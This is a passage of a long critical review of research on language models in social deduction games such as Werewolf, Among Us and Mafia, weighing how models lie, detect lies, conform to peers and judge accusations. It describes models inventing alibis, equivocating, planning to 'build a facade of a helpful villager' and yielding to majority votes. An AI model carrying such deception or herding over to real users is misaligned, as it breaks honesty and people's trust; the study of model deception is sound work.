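Cui and colleagues also asked five language models to judge whether a single statement came from an ordinary wolf or an ordinary villager. Each judge first saw two examples of each kind, written by the same model in other games. Accuracy ranged from 60.8% for GPT-oss-120b to 70.2% for GLM-5.3-flash, compared with 50% for guessing. If a judge makes errors equally often on wolves and villagers, these figures correspond to likelihood ratios of about 1.6 and 2.4. A verdict from the best judge would then be considerably stronger evidence than any single word category.

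The judges scored lower without the examples, between 52.9% and 60.8%. This suggests that they had succeeded partly by learning how a particular model talks in each role, since they had seen its name and samples of its speech. Similarly, classifiers trained on one model's wolves and villagers were right only 52.7% of the time about statements by the other models, close to guessing.

The judges' accuracy also does not show that they relied on tone. A single statement can contain a role claim or an argument about a vote, and a judge could consider why a wolf would make it. The experiment removed most of the context such reasoning needs, but Cui and colleagues could not identify which features of a statement the judges used.

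### Changing the role and keeping the conversation

Wolves and villagers in real games speak at different moments and after different experiences. To hold these constant, Cui and colleagues took 200 points where a villager was about to speak and gave six models the conversation up to each point. Each model wrote the next statement once as an ordinary villager, once as a wolf told to speak like an ordinary villager, and once as a wolf told to avoid suspicion, for a total of 3,600 statements.

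When the prompt made the speaker a wolf posing as a villager, words of certainty rose by 0.164 per 100 words and words of uncertainty by 0.053. The same odd combination had appeared in the real games, but here the conversation was identical and no wolf had survived longer than another. The prompt also did not name the wolf's partners, so the models cannot have been trying to protect them. Emotional intensification rose by 0.095, but this effect again disappeared when *tai* was excluded.

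Words of logical reasoning were slightly more common among wolves in the real games but less common among wolves in this test, so not every pattern carried over. The prompts also changed the speaker's identity and the instruction on how to speak at the same time. A model told that its "true identity" is a wolf may write more emphatically because the prompt draws attention to the role, whether or not it misleads anyone.

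Cui and colleagues stress that they describe language linked to a role and have not verified any lying, since they did not check whether individual statements were true. They also had no human games for comparison, so the patterns might be typical of anyone who plays a wolf, human or model.

### Vagueness or outright lies?

Two studies of Among Us tried to label the kinds of deception players used, and they got nearly opposite results. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-only games with four to eight players. Llama 3.2, a 2024 model family, played every role. Google's Gemini then sorted statements into falsification (stating something false), concealment (leaving out relevant facts) and equivocation (misleading through vagueness). Equivocation made up 91.2% of the statements labeled deceptive, falsification 2.2%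 and concealment 0.7%, with the rest unclassified.

*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the same three categories for speech in a three-dimensional version of the game. In its first experiment, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B played 192 games. A language model labeled 4,492 acts of verbal deception by the impostors, of which 92% were falsification, 7% concealment and 1% equivocation. More than a third of the acts were counter-accusations.

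The two studies used different models and different labeling rules. Ahn and colleagues divided the categories into specific acts, such as inventing an alibi or claiming to have seen something. Milkowski and Weninger used the three broad categories, and Gemini also applied them to the crewmates, who had no role to hide. Their example of equivocation is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened," which an honest crewmate could also say. The label therefore seems to reflect vagueness more than intent to mislead.

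The rarity of concealment raises a similar doubt. Fewer than 1% of deceptive statements were labeled as concealment, even though an impostor who has killed somebody and talks about anything else is withholding the most relevant fact in the game. A labeler can't see an omission from the words alone, and can't recognize a false alibi without knowing where the player really was.

Milkowski and Weninger also classified each statement by its purpose. About 98% of all statements were directives, such as a suggestion to check a room together. Statements of fact, including denials and explanations, made up 1.7% of what impostors said and 0.5% of what crewmates said. The likelihood ratio is 3.4, far higher than for the word categories in Werewolf. But an impostor makes a statement of fact only about once in 60 turns, so listeners can rarely use this cue.

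Equivocation did not help the impostors win. Games with more ejections had more equivocation, which the researchers interpret as a response to social pressure. But the pattern may just reflect the amount of talk, because every ejection requires a meeting where all survivors speak.

### Harder to detect, or better at deceiving?

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared deception by models and people more directly. It used 35 games of Mafia played by GPT-4o, each with two mafiosi and eight bystanders, and 28 human games from Ibraheem and colleagues' collection. A detector built on GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, read the transcripts with the roles removed and named two suspects in each. The table gives the share of transcripts where it named at least one mafioso.

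| Transcript up to the end of | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |
| All days together | 52% of 111 | 59% of 87 |
| Random guessing | 38% | 40% |

The figures are too uncertain to support Kao and colleagues' conclusion that language models deceive better than people in this setting. Even if all 198 transcripts were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 37% of the time. They are not independent, because the same game appears once for each day it lasted, which further weakens the evidence. The order also reverses on day 4, though few games got that far. The human games had slightly fewer players on average, which made guessing a little easier and accounts for about 2.5 of the 6.4 points between the two overall rates.

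Even if a larger study confirmed the difference, something other than skill at deception could explain it. The GPT-4o players wrote about 110 words per message and the humans about six, or roughly 29,500 words against 430 over a whole game. Kao and colleagues rejected the idea that the long transcripts had overwhelmed the detector, because the detector's accuracy rose as it read more days. But later days also bring more votes and deaths, which are useful evidence, so the detector could improve from day to day and still do worse than it would have with shorter messages.

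Detection also depends on how the innocent players speak. A detector identifies mafiosi by how they differ from bystanders, and that difference can shrink because the mafiosi sound innocent or because the bystanders sound guilty. In one GPT-4o game, the detector accused a bystander named Ronny, partly for taking a defensive stance and subtly suggesting that others were steering the conversation. If GPT-4o writes this way in every role, its mafiosi are hard to detect even if they aren't skilled at deception. The detector also counted the votes Ronny had received from several players against him, so his language alone did not cause the mistake.

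The result could also depend on the detector. It presumably learned what typical mafia behavior looks like from text about human games, which may have made human mafiosi easier for it to recognize. A more recent model, or one shown examples of GPT-4o in both roles, might reverse the result. The judges in the Werewolf study improved considerably after seeing only a few examples.

A fairer test of deceptive skill would put human and model mafiosi in games with the same kind of bystanders and measure whether the bystanders came to trust them. Kao and colleagues compared only the detector's success afterward, and did not report how often either kind of mafia won. Given their result, GPT-4o could be a better deceiver than the human players, an equally good one, or a worse one whose bystanders happened to look suspicious.

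### Voices, faces and movement

Players around a table can also hear and see one another. Researchers have used recordings of Werewolf to classify deceivers from audio (Chittaranjan and Hung, 2010) and from video (Demyanov and colleagues, 2015). *Werewolf Among Us*, a multimodal collection that Lai and colleagues published in 2023, focuses instead on how players persuade one another, statement by statement. Honest players need to persuade people too, so arguing hard is not necessarily a sign of deceit.

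Ahn and colleagues built a version of Among Us in the video game Minecraft, where eight language model agents, two of them impostors, walk around a three-dimensional map. The researchers annotated 48 games by hand, then listed 23 deceptive acts, 11 of them non-verbal. An impostor can, for example, pretend to work on a task, follow a victim, wait until no witness is near, run from the body or walk past it without reporting it.

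In the first experiment, non-verbal acts correlated most strongly with impostor wins. The correlation was 0.43 for taking witnesses into account when killing and 0.41 for fleeing afterward. Among verbal acts, turning a target's own words against them had the strongest correlation, at 0.21, and inventing an alibi had almost none. Ahn and colleagues conclude that non-verbal deception contributes more to winning than verbal deception.

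The game's rules partly explain this. Impostors win by reducing the number of crewmates, so every kill brings them closer to victory, however well they hide it. Talk also had little chance to affect the outcome, since only 7 of the crewmates' 105 wins in 192 games came from voting out the impostors. They won the other 98 by finishing their tasks. If votes had decided more games, lying well at meetings might have mattered more.

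In a second experiment with 12 models, Ahn and colleagues examined the three most and the three least successful impostors. The successful ones faked task work an average of 12.6 times per game, compared with 1.9 times for the unsuccessful ones. Across these six models, the correlation between faking tasks and winning was 0.72, but across the 192 games of the first experiment it was −0.07. With only six models, the higher correlation may be due to chance. It may also be that more capable models fake more tasks and also do other things that help them win.

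When impostors had only their first-person view, they killed no one in ten games. In the main experiments, all players therefore also received a text description of the whole map with everyone's last known position, which human players don't get. Crewmates thus observed suspicious movements partly through text.

Ahn and colleagues measured which acts accompany winning, not how strongly each act would point to an impostor if a crewmate saw it. Some of these acts would be strategic evidence. For example, a crewmate who finds a body has good reason to report it, while an impostor may gain time by leaving it there. Someone who saw a player walk past a body could therefore suspect that player from the incentives alone, without knowing how guilty people move.

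## How can an experiment show which skill a model is using?

In ordinary Werewolf, wolves often look suspicious because they are hiding their role. A villager who relies on these cues votes for whoever seems most suspicious. A villager who reasons about incentives wants to eliminate the wolves and starts with the player most likely to be one, so both villagers often cast the same vote. When following suspicious-looking cues leads to the same action as reasoning about incentives, a condition called cue sufficiency, a high score doesn't show which skill a model is using.

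The wolves' votes are no more revealing, because a wolf wants to eliminate villagers and the villager everyone already suspects is the easiest to eliminate.

Recent scores are just as ambiguous. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten models play one another at 22 games. As villagers in Werewolf, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o cast 77% and 76% of their daytime votes for a wolf, compared with 43% for random voting and 16% for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. Both GPT models became more accurate from the first day to the second, as inspections and earlier votes accumulated. They may have drawn inferences from that record, but they may also have picked up cues from the wolves' extra day of talking.

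### Taking the discussion away

An experimenter can remove a source of evidence and see how the score changes. In 2023 O'Gara ran *Hoodwinked* with and without the discussion that normally follows a murder. The table shows how often the players banished the killer when the same model controlled every player.

| Model | Without discussion | With discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Curie | 33% | 55% |
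| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 43% |

With 100 games in each condition, Curie's improvement is too large for chance to explain. GPT-3.5's improvement could be luck, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine. Both models are now very old.

Much of the benefit probably came from testimony, since players who did not see a killing can learn who did it only by listening. In one game, Sally says she saw Lena kill Bryce in the hallway. Lena replies that she was in the bathroom and that Sally is framing her. Tim, who saw nothing, finds Sally convincing. He may have considered which of them had a reason to lie, but he may equally have preferred the speaker who sounded surer, or believed the first accusation he heard. Removing the discussion removes all three possibilities at once, so it cannot show which one explains his judgment.

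Eyewitnesses' votes isolate the effect of deception better, because eyewitnesses already know who the killer is. Curie's eyewitnesses voted for the killer 82% of the time without discussion and 70% with it, a drop O'Gara attributes to the killer's lies. GPT-3.5's eyewitnesses always voted correctly. Since Curie got 18% of these votes wrong even without discussion, the longer prompt that discussion creates may also have confused it.

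Rahimirad et al.'s tests of GRAIL without moves or without language have the same limitation. Discussion also gives a model more text in which to reason before it votes, so He et al. compared the same deals with and without discussion and added a control in which players reasoned privately.

*Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (2026) also objects that an improvement over silent play has no fixed scale, and that the same discussion can help the hunted minority as well as the majority. The study instead compares Mafia games between Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, in groups of 8 to 100, with exact results for a game in which the daytime votes are blind. This baseline shows how far discussion shifted the balance between the two sides, but not which skill caused the shift.

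### Keeping the content and changing the wording

A finer method changes the wording of the players' speeches but keeps their content. *Beyond Survival* (2025) replaces the speeches in Werewolf games with short, neutral summaries, which people check for accuracy. The summaries keep every claim, vote and speaker but drop commands and instruction-like phrasing. A model that judges only by content should give the same answer to both versions.

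*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to games in progress. In its version of Werewolf, an agent first chooses a formal message, such as a recommendation that player 2 vote against player 1, and then puts it into words. A rewriting program can therefore change the words and check them against the message. The researchers saved 30 games at the start of each day and replayed each day with one player's speech reworded throughout. Some versions used simpler or richer vocabulary, and others made the speaker blunter or friendlier.

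DeepSeek's deepseek-chat, which played every seat, can answer the same prompt differently each time. Li and colleagues therefore also replayed each day without changing the wording, and 14% to 16% of the other players' votes still changed. Without that control, researchers could easily mistake this noise for an effect of language.

Across 4,335 replays, rewording had almost no effect on how reliable the other players thought the speaker was, altering the average change in their ratings by no more than about 0.03 points on a ten-point scale. Simpler and richer language each changed votes about 4 percentage points more often than a neutral paraphrase did, but no effect on votes or night actions was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

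Ignoring these features was sensible. In a separate set of unaltered games, 87% of the wolves' statements and 88% of the ordinary villagers' were blunt, so politeness was almost no evidence of a player's role (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

The researchers had to leave out the cues that people most readily associate with lying. They did not test hedging because it also weakens the accusation. When a player says "it might be Ben", the doubt is both a behavioral cue and part of the claim, so no rewriting can change one without the other. They dropped indirect hints because two reviewers agreed that the meaning had survived in only 8% of the rewritten examples. The null result therefore applies to vocabulary and courtesy, but not to evasiveness.

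Nor does indifference to wording imply strategic inference. A model could ignore tone completely and vote for whoever has attracted the most accusations.

### Giving one player a reason to look guilty

Mittal's *Triadic Werewolf*, from June 2026, changes the rules so that cues and incentives can conflict. The ten players are six villagers, a doctor, two wolves and the Jester, who wins only if the others vote it out. If they do, everyone else loses immediately, so voting out a suspicious-looking player is no longer safe.

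| Voter | Best response to a suspicious player without a Jester | With a Jester |
|---|---|---|
| Villager | Vote for them | Weigh the chance of a wolf against the chance of losing the game |
| Wolf, if the player is not a partner | Vote for them | Vote for someone else |

The wolf's choice is the cleaner test because a wolf knows who its partner is. Before anyone dies, a wolf and its partner face eight other players: six villagers, the doctor and the Jester. To the wolf, each of the eight has a 1 in 8 chance of being the Jester.

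Suppose that Jesters contradict themselves 70% of the time and ordinary players 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a contradiction is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, which raises the odds to 1 to 3, so a non-partner who contradicts themselves has a 25% chance of being the Jester. For a non-partner who doesn't, the ratio is 0.3/0.7 and the probability falls to about 6%.

The wolf gains about the same from removing any ordinary player, so it gives up almost nothing by voting for a consistent player instead of a contradictory one, and this cuts its risk of losing immediately from 25% to 6%. A wolf who keeps voting for the most suspicious non-partner either has not considered the Jester's incentives or has another reason for the vote.

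A villager's position is harder. Nine other players remain, of whom two are wolves, one is the Jester and six are ordinary. If wolves contradict themselves as often as Jesters do, the same rates give these probabilities:

| Who is judging, and what the player does | Wolf | Jester | Villager or doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf judging a non-partner who shows the cue | – | 25% | 75% |
| Wolf judging a non-partner who does not | – | 6% | 94% |
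| Villager judging a player who shows the cue | 36% | 18% | 46% |
| Villager judging a player who does not | 12% | 6% | 82% |

To a villager, a player is twice as likely to be a wolf as to be the Jester, whether or not the player shows the cue. The cue therefore helps the villager pick out the wolves and the Jester from the other players, but not tell wolves from the Jester. Villagers who never vote anyone out will lose to the wolves' night kills, so a villager who votes for the main suspect may have reasoned well.

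Even excellent villagers would often lose. Suppose they have cleared everyone except the two wolves and the Jester, can't tell those three apart, and remove one at random each day. Ignoring night kills, they have a one-in-three chance of removing both wolves before the Jester and winning, and the Jester wins otherwise.

### What happened in the games

Mittal ran 60 games. In each game, one model (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 or Llama-3.3-70B) filled every seat. In half of the games, the Jester had a learning loop. After each of these games, the model reviewed the transcript and added lessons to a file, which it received the next time it played the Jester. No other role had one. Each row of the table covers ten games.

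| Model | Jester's learning loop | Villagers won | Wolves won | Jester won | Games in which a wolf voted for the Jester on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Off | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | On | 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Off | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | On | 3 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Off | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | On | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The Jester won 33 of 60 games, or 55%. The abstract's figure of 60–70% fits four of the six rows, but not DeepSeek or Llama without the learning loop. The margins of error are also wide because each row covers only ten games. A Jester that wins seven of ten games has a 95% interval of 40% to 89%, and one that wins three of ten has an interval of 11% to 60%.

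In a control without a Jester, the villagers won all 11 games. With so few games, their true win rate could be as low as about 72%, but even that is higher than in any row of the table. Results from an ordinary game can therefore be misleading, since villagers with a perfect record there often lost once a third side was added. But the control doesn't show that the villagers had relied on cues, because the Jester also makes the game harder for players who reason well. The overall Jester win rate is lower than the two-thirds expected if villagers can identify the three conspicuous players but can't tell them apart.

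The control also depends on wolves who are easy to spot. On a scale from 0 to 1, players in Mittal's games gave wolves and Jesters average suspicion ratings of 0.65 to 0.81, compared with 0.22 to 0.51 for villagers and the doctor. The game program came from *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), whose own two-sided games went very differently. Wolves won 70% of them and villagers 10%. Average suspicion was 55% for the seer and 61% for the doctor, higher than the wolves' 53%, partly because the seer and the doctor also had secrets to keep. (*WOLF* reports 100 games, but its total of 324 statements, at 32.4 per game, suggests ten.) In games like these, even a two-sided set-up does not guarantee cue sufficiency, because a player who faithfully followed the cues would often vote out the doctor.

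In Mittal's main runs, each name kept the same role from game to game, so a model biased against a certain name would have been biased against the same role every time. Mittal reran the experiment for GPT-4.1 with the roles shuffled and regards the rerun as confirming the findings. But lessons from the learning loop, which had lowered GPT-4.1's win rate as the Jester by 10 percentage points in the main runs, raised it by 31 points with shuffled roles. Mittal did not repeat the shuffled test for the other two models, and one of DeepSeek's lessons mentions a player called Joy, so their apparent gains from learning may partly reflect the fixed names.

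The gains may have been due to chance. DeepSeek's Jester improved from three wins in ten games to seven in ten, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. Without any lessons, Llama's Jester won one of its first five games and three of its next five.

The content of the lessons may be no better as evidence of strategic inference, because it was not classified consistently. Mittal classified 141 lessons by whether they contrasted two ways other players might see the Jester, such as looking like a wolf without looking like a villager. This contrast appeared in 15% of DeepSeek's lessons, 5% of GPT-4.1's and none of Llama's. Two language models that repeated the classification ranked the three models in the same order, but their agreement with the original labels on individual lessons was no better than chance.

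The instructions had also supplied much of the idea. The Jester's prompt included an instruction to seem like a wolf and not like a Jester, and the prompt for writing lessons included the explanation that the Jester would lose if the villagers thought it was one of them. DeepSeek was given this contrast, though it may have worked out how to apply it.

### Did the wolves fail to reason?

Mittal's strongest evidence comes from GPT-4.1's wolves. In 13 of 20 games (65%), at least one of them voted for the Jester on the first day. If wolves voted at random for anyone but their partners, this would happen in roughly 13% to 27% of games, depending on whether they voted together and whether anyone had died in the night. The rates for DeepSeek's wolves (25%) and Llama's (35%) are not clearly different from random voting.

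In the other seven GPT-4.1 games, the Jester died at night without having spoken. Mittal attributes the silence to low bids for a turn to speak, but a Jester killed on the first night would also have been silent. If that is what happened, the wolves chose their victim before anyone spoke. Wolves choosing at random among eight non-partners would have killed the Jester in two or three of 20 games, so seven would suggest that something other than chance, possibly the name, influenced their choice.

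Mittal counts six of these night kills as self-sabotage and concludes that GPT-4.1's wolves sabotaged 19 of their 20 games. But killing the Jester at night removes the danger that the village will vote the Jester out, and the wolves' prompt explicitly allowed it. It also uses up a kill that might have removed a villager, so it may or may not be worth it. Only the 13 votes look like a failure to consider the Jester's incentives.

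Mittal tested whether anyone could have recognized the Jester by having DeepSeek-V3.1 read the public transcripts of 54 games and name the hidden roles from the viewpoint of each surviving player. It labeled the Jester correctly 25.1% of the time. Mittal compares this with a chance rate of 25% for four roles and concludes that the transcripts contained nothing that distinguished a Jester from a wolf.

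That chance rate assumes the judge used the four labels equally often. The judge identified 84% of villagers correctly, so it probably labeled most players as villagers and few as Jesters. A judge that named one Jester at random among nine players would be right only 11% of the time, so 25% would be well above chance. The transcripts may therefore have contained some evidence that the judge or the villagers could use.

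If they did not, this excuses the villagers but not the wolves. Villagers had to separate Jesters from wolves by their behavior. A wolf already knew its partner, so any other player who looked like a wolf was either the Jester or an innocent player who happened to look suspicious. Because the suspicion ratings of Jesters and villagers were so far apart, looking like a wolf should have been stronger evidence of being the Jester than the invented rates of 70% and 30% imply.

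The judge scored about the same from a wolf's seat (25.9%) as from a villager's (24.4%). But Mittal describes the judge as reading the public transcript, which doesn't name anyone's partner. If it had only the transcript, it lacked the partner's identity, the one fact that makes a wolf's position special, so the comparison doesn't show what real wolves could have inferred. If it was also given the partner's identity, it made remarkably little use of that information.

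The wolves might also have recognized the danger and followed the majority anyway. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, asked six models to vote on which fruit to display in a room. They gave each model a preference for one fruit and then told it that other participants preferred the other. Four of the six switched more often when everyone would see their votes, as in Mittal's games. Neither fruit was correct, so the models can't have switched merely because they treated the others as better informed.

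Peers influence models less when a question has a right answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models a wrong answer that seven peers agreed on. The models adopted it in 13% of cases on average, and in 7% when they reasoned before answering. Both rates are far below GPT-4.1's 65%, but these questions were easier to settle than the first day of a Werewolf game. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that models conform more when they are uncertain.

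Such results may not carry over to live games. In *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a herd effect from an earlier study shrank, and in some set-ups disappeared, when agents talked with each other instead of reading a tally of others' choices. Mittal's agents also held discussions.

Conformity also fits some of the three models better than others. Mittal's breakdown of the wolves' defeats lists 32 votes in which they helped remove the Jester, one fewer than the table of wins.

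| Model | Times the group voted out the Jester | Times a wolf joined on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13 | 13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10 | 3 |

DeepSeek's wolves usually stayed out of the vote that lost them the game, so they were not simply following the crowd. It is doubtful that this was strategic inference, because their other votes suggest they may have been voting haphazardly rather than carefully. With the learning loop on, a DeepSeek wolf voted for its own partner on the first ballot in three of ten games, although the prompt told wolves never to do so unless their cover absolutely required it.

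A wolf also has a strategic reason to join the majority. On the first day, the leading target in GPT-4.1's games received 82% of the votes on average, or about seven out of nine. Without the two wolves' votes, five would remain, which is still a majority. A wolf who expects the vote to pass regardless loses nothing by joining it. If the target is the Jester, the game is over either way, and if the target is a villager, the wolf gains some cover. The wolves' prompt contained conflicting instructions to imitate a real villager's thinking and to avoid voting for someone who seemed too suspicious.

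A wolf who understood all this would still have tried to turn the discussion toward someone else before the vote. Vote counts don't measure that effort, so it would be better to look for it in the wolves' speeches.

I think cue reading is still the simplest explanation for GPT-4.1's behavior, because its players voted for their own top suspect more consistently than the other models' players. That would be surprising if they had been suppressing their own judgment to fit in. The voting pattern is weaker evidence against deliberate disguise, since the whole group tended to suspect the same player.

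Because the prompt included the warning, success would also not have shown that a wolf had considered why a player might want to look guilty. It could have avoided the Jester just by following the instruction. Llama 3.3 dates from December 2024, GPT-4.1 from April 2025 and DeepSeek-V3.1 from August 2025, so all three were behind the leading models when Mittal's results appeared. Better results from a newer model with the same prompt could still come from following the instruction.

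A model's vote may not reflect what it believes. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that models which gave in to a unanimous majority still represented their original premise internally. A better version of Mittal's test would therefore omit the warning, ask one wolf which player it thought was the Jester, and then give that wolf the deciding vote on a secret ballot. The wolf would have no majority to follow and could not use its vote to look innocent. If it named the Jester correctly and then voted for that player, it would have failed to reason from the payoffs. If it named someone else, it would have misread the evidence.

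## How do models judge what other players say?

Most of the evidence in a social deduction game comes from the other players, some of whom are lying. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), which studies how models respond to pressure from users, describes two checks a listener can make. One is whether the speaker may be incompetent or ill-intentioned, and the other is whether the claim conflicts with what the listener already knows. A strategic listener connects the two by asking what the speaker would gain if the others believed the claim.

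### What an accusation is worth

Villagers may accuse an innocent player by mistake, but only wolves have a reason to do so deliberately. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) describes a game in which a model playing a wolf claims to have inspected an innocent player and found them to be a wolf, then persuades the group to eliminate them.

Wolves also accuse or vote against their own partners to win trust, a tactic listed as "bussing" in Fandom's *Forum Mafia Terminology*. In another game from the 2023 paper, a wolf votes against a partner the seer has exposed.

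How informative an accusation is therefore depends on how often each side makes each kind of accusation. Take a seven-player game with two wolves in which everyone accuses one other player. Suppose the village side accuses a wolf half the time, compared with a third if it guessed at random, and wolves accuse their partner 10% of the time. A villager who hears an accusation should then update as follows.

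| What the listener knows about the accuser | Target is a wolf, before | Target is a wolf, after |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly on the village side | 40% | 57% |
| Nothing | 33% | 43% |
| Certainly a wolf | 20% | 12% |

The rates are invented, but an accusation from a known wolf will count in the target's favor whenever wolves avoid accusing their partners. With these rates, an accusation makes the target more suspicious until the listener is about 71% sure that the accuser is a wolf, and less suspicious beyond that point. It barely changes the accuser's own probability of being a wolf, which falls from 33% to 32%, because wolves in this example accuse as often as everyone else.

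Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, use a more general version of this reasoning, which they take from cognitive psychology. It assumes that speakers choose their words to increase a combined reward:

combined reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ ranges from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The speaker favors statements that would produce a high combined reward if a naive listener acted on them. A vigilant listener works backward from the statement to what is probably true. In Werewolf, village-side players win or lose together, so λ makes no difference between them, and the listener mainly has to work out whether the speaker is a wolf.

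A possible motive for a player's statement is not enough to show that the player is mafia, though. In one Mafia game, a GPT-4-Turbo detector used by Kao and colleagues accused a bystander called Elliot, reasoning that his accusations against two others could be a way to deflect suspicion from himself and a partner. Bystanders accuse people too, so Elliot's accusations would be evidence against him only if mafiosi made such accusations more often than bystanders do.

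### How accusations change a model's beliefs

*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) measured how models respond to accusations in 200 seven-player games of Werewolf, each with two wolves, a seer, a doctor and three villagers. Seven open-weight models supplied the players. Claude Opus 4.6 marked 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. Two of the researchers relabeled 150 of these messages, and Claude's labels matched theirs 96% of the time.

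For each message, the researchers reconstructed what one or two surviving village-side players had seen. They gave that history to the model and asked it to rate the accuser and the target from −3 (strongly village side) to +3 (strongly wolf side). They then showed it the message, along with its earlier ratings, and asked how far the message shifted its belief about each player, again from −3 to +3. They tested 29 open-weight models of 1 to 120 billion parameters, running some both with and without written reasoning, which made 40 configurations.

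Before reading the message, the models rated actual wolves as more wolf-like than villagers. The gap was 0.80 points for models with up to 4 billion parameters and about 1.3 points for those with more than 10 billion.

A direct accusation raised suspicion of the target by an average of 0.98 when the accuser was on the village side and 0.74 when the accuser was a wolf. Softer expressions of suspicion had about half the effect. Accusing someone also lowered suspicion of the accuser, by 0.51 for village-side accusers and 0.34 for wolves.

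The results look different when split by how much the model had trusted the accuser. Ratings of −2 and −3 count as trust, and +2 and +3 as distrust. The table covers accusations and suspicions that wolves voiced.

| Model size (parameters) | Target, if the model trusted the accuser | Target, if neutral | Target, if it distrusted the accuser | Accuser, if it distrusted the accuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
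| Up to 4 billion | +0.72 | +0.50 | +0.30 | −0.56 |
| 5–9 billion | +1.18 | +0.37 | +0.26 | −0.71 |
| 10–29 billion | +0.97 | +0.62 | +0.15 | +0.18 |
| 30 billion or more | +1.00 | +0.60 | −0.12 | +0.47 |
| Six closed models | +0.81 | +0.05 | −0.62 | +0.87 |

The smallest models became more suspicious of the accused player even when they already thought the accuser was a wolf, and they also became less suspicious of the accuser. In the same situation, the largest open-weight models became slightly less suspicious of the accused, as a strategic listener should.

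Not all of the small positive shifts are mistakes. In the worked example, an accusation counts against the target until the listener is about 71% sure that the accuser is guilty, and a rating of +2 may express less certainty than that. The improved opinion of the accuser is harder to justify.

Yang and colleagues left closed models out of the main test but included six in a preliminary run, shown in the last row: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.6-luna, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Before an accusation, these models separated wolves from villagers much better, by 2.01 points. After a wolf directly accused another player, their suspicion of the target fell by 0.13 on average, while their suspicion of the accuser rose by 0.50. The study's conclusion that models struggle to combine what someone says with who says it therefore applies much better to the open-weight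 models than to these six.

Even when the closed models had no firm opinion of the accuser, they raised their suspicion of the target by only 0.05 if the accuser was a wolf, compared with 0.35 if the accuser was on the village side. They may have noticed something in the wolves' messages, such as a weak argument or an evasive tone, or they may have already rated the wolves slightly worse within the neutral range.

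### Is it a mistake to believe a trusted player?

Across the 40 open-weight configurations, a trusted accuser raised suspicion of the target by 0.94 when the accuser was on the village side and 0.96 when the accuser was a wolf. Yang and colleagues conclude that models that trust an accuser tend to accept the accusation without considering that the accuser may be mistaken or deceptive.

The near-equality does not show this, because a listener who had carefully allowed for deception would produce the same two averages. The listener doesn't know which trusted accusers are wolves, so it can treat them differently only if something in the message or the record reveals them. Suppose a listener in the worked example is 90% sure that the accuser is on the village side. It should raise its probability that the target is a wolf from 38% to 53%, even in the one case in ten where the accuser turns out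 to be a wolf.

If the model made a mistake, it may have trusted a wolf earlier, shifted too far, or missed a flaw in the accusation. Telling these apart requires knowing how often the players each model trusted were really wolves and how often trusted players' accusations were correct, and the average shifts don't show either.

Accusations from trusted village-side players had about the same effect on the models whether they were true (0.94) or false (0.96). The models didn't distinguish true accusations from false ones by their content, though the accusers may not have given usable reasons. Among models of at least 30 billion parameters, false accusations had a slightly larger effect, possibly because the real wolves were already under suspicion.

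The drop in suspicion toward the accuser is a clearer sign that the models are credulous. In the worked example, the accuser's probability of being a wolf falls by about a seventh as much as the target's rises. In the study, the accuser's suspicion rating typically fell by about half as much as the target's rose. A larger drop would be justified if wolves usually kept quiet, but a wolf can easily accuse someone.

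Deceivers can also plan to earn trust before they use it. *Even More Deception* (2026) reproduces the written reasoning of one player who intends to "build a facade of a helpful villager" and steer the vote later. A strategic listener should therefore consider how a player earned trust. A seer's finding is much better evidence than a friendly manner, if the seer is genuine. The ratings in the belief-shift study combine both kinds of evidence in a single number.

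The way Yang and colleagues asked their questions also adds some uncertainty. Models may have anchored on their earlier ratings and reported only small changes. The researchers considered asking for the second rating independently, but then a model might have reassessed the whole game instead of the new message. The wording could also have led models to overstate changes, since asking how far a message shifted a belief suggests that it did. Zero was still the most common answer, at 33% to 45% depending on model size. A neutral message would have been a useful control, but every message in the test contained a suspicion or an accusation.

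No people took the test, and other comparisons with humans are only loosely related to it. In *Helmsman of the Masses?* (2024), eight students each played five games of Werewolf with six players run by GLM-3. The study recorded decisions before and after a statement by the Sheriff, a player with special influence. Its measure of changed decisions was 0.083 for the students and 0.126 for the models in simulated games. The students were somewhat harder to sway, but the sample is tiny and the model is old.

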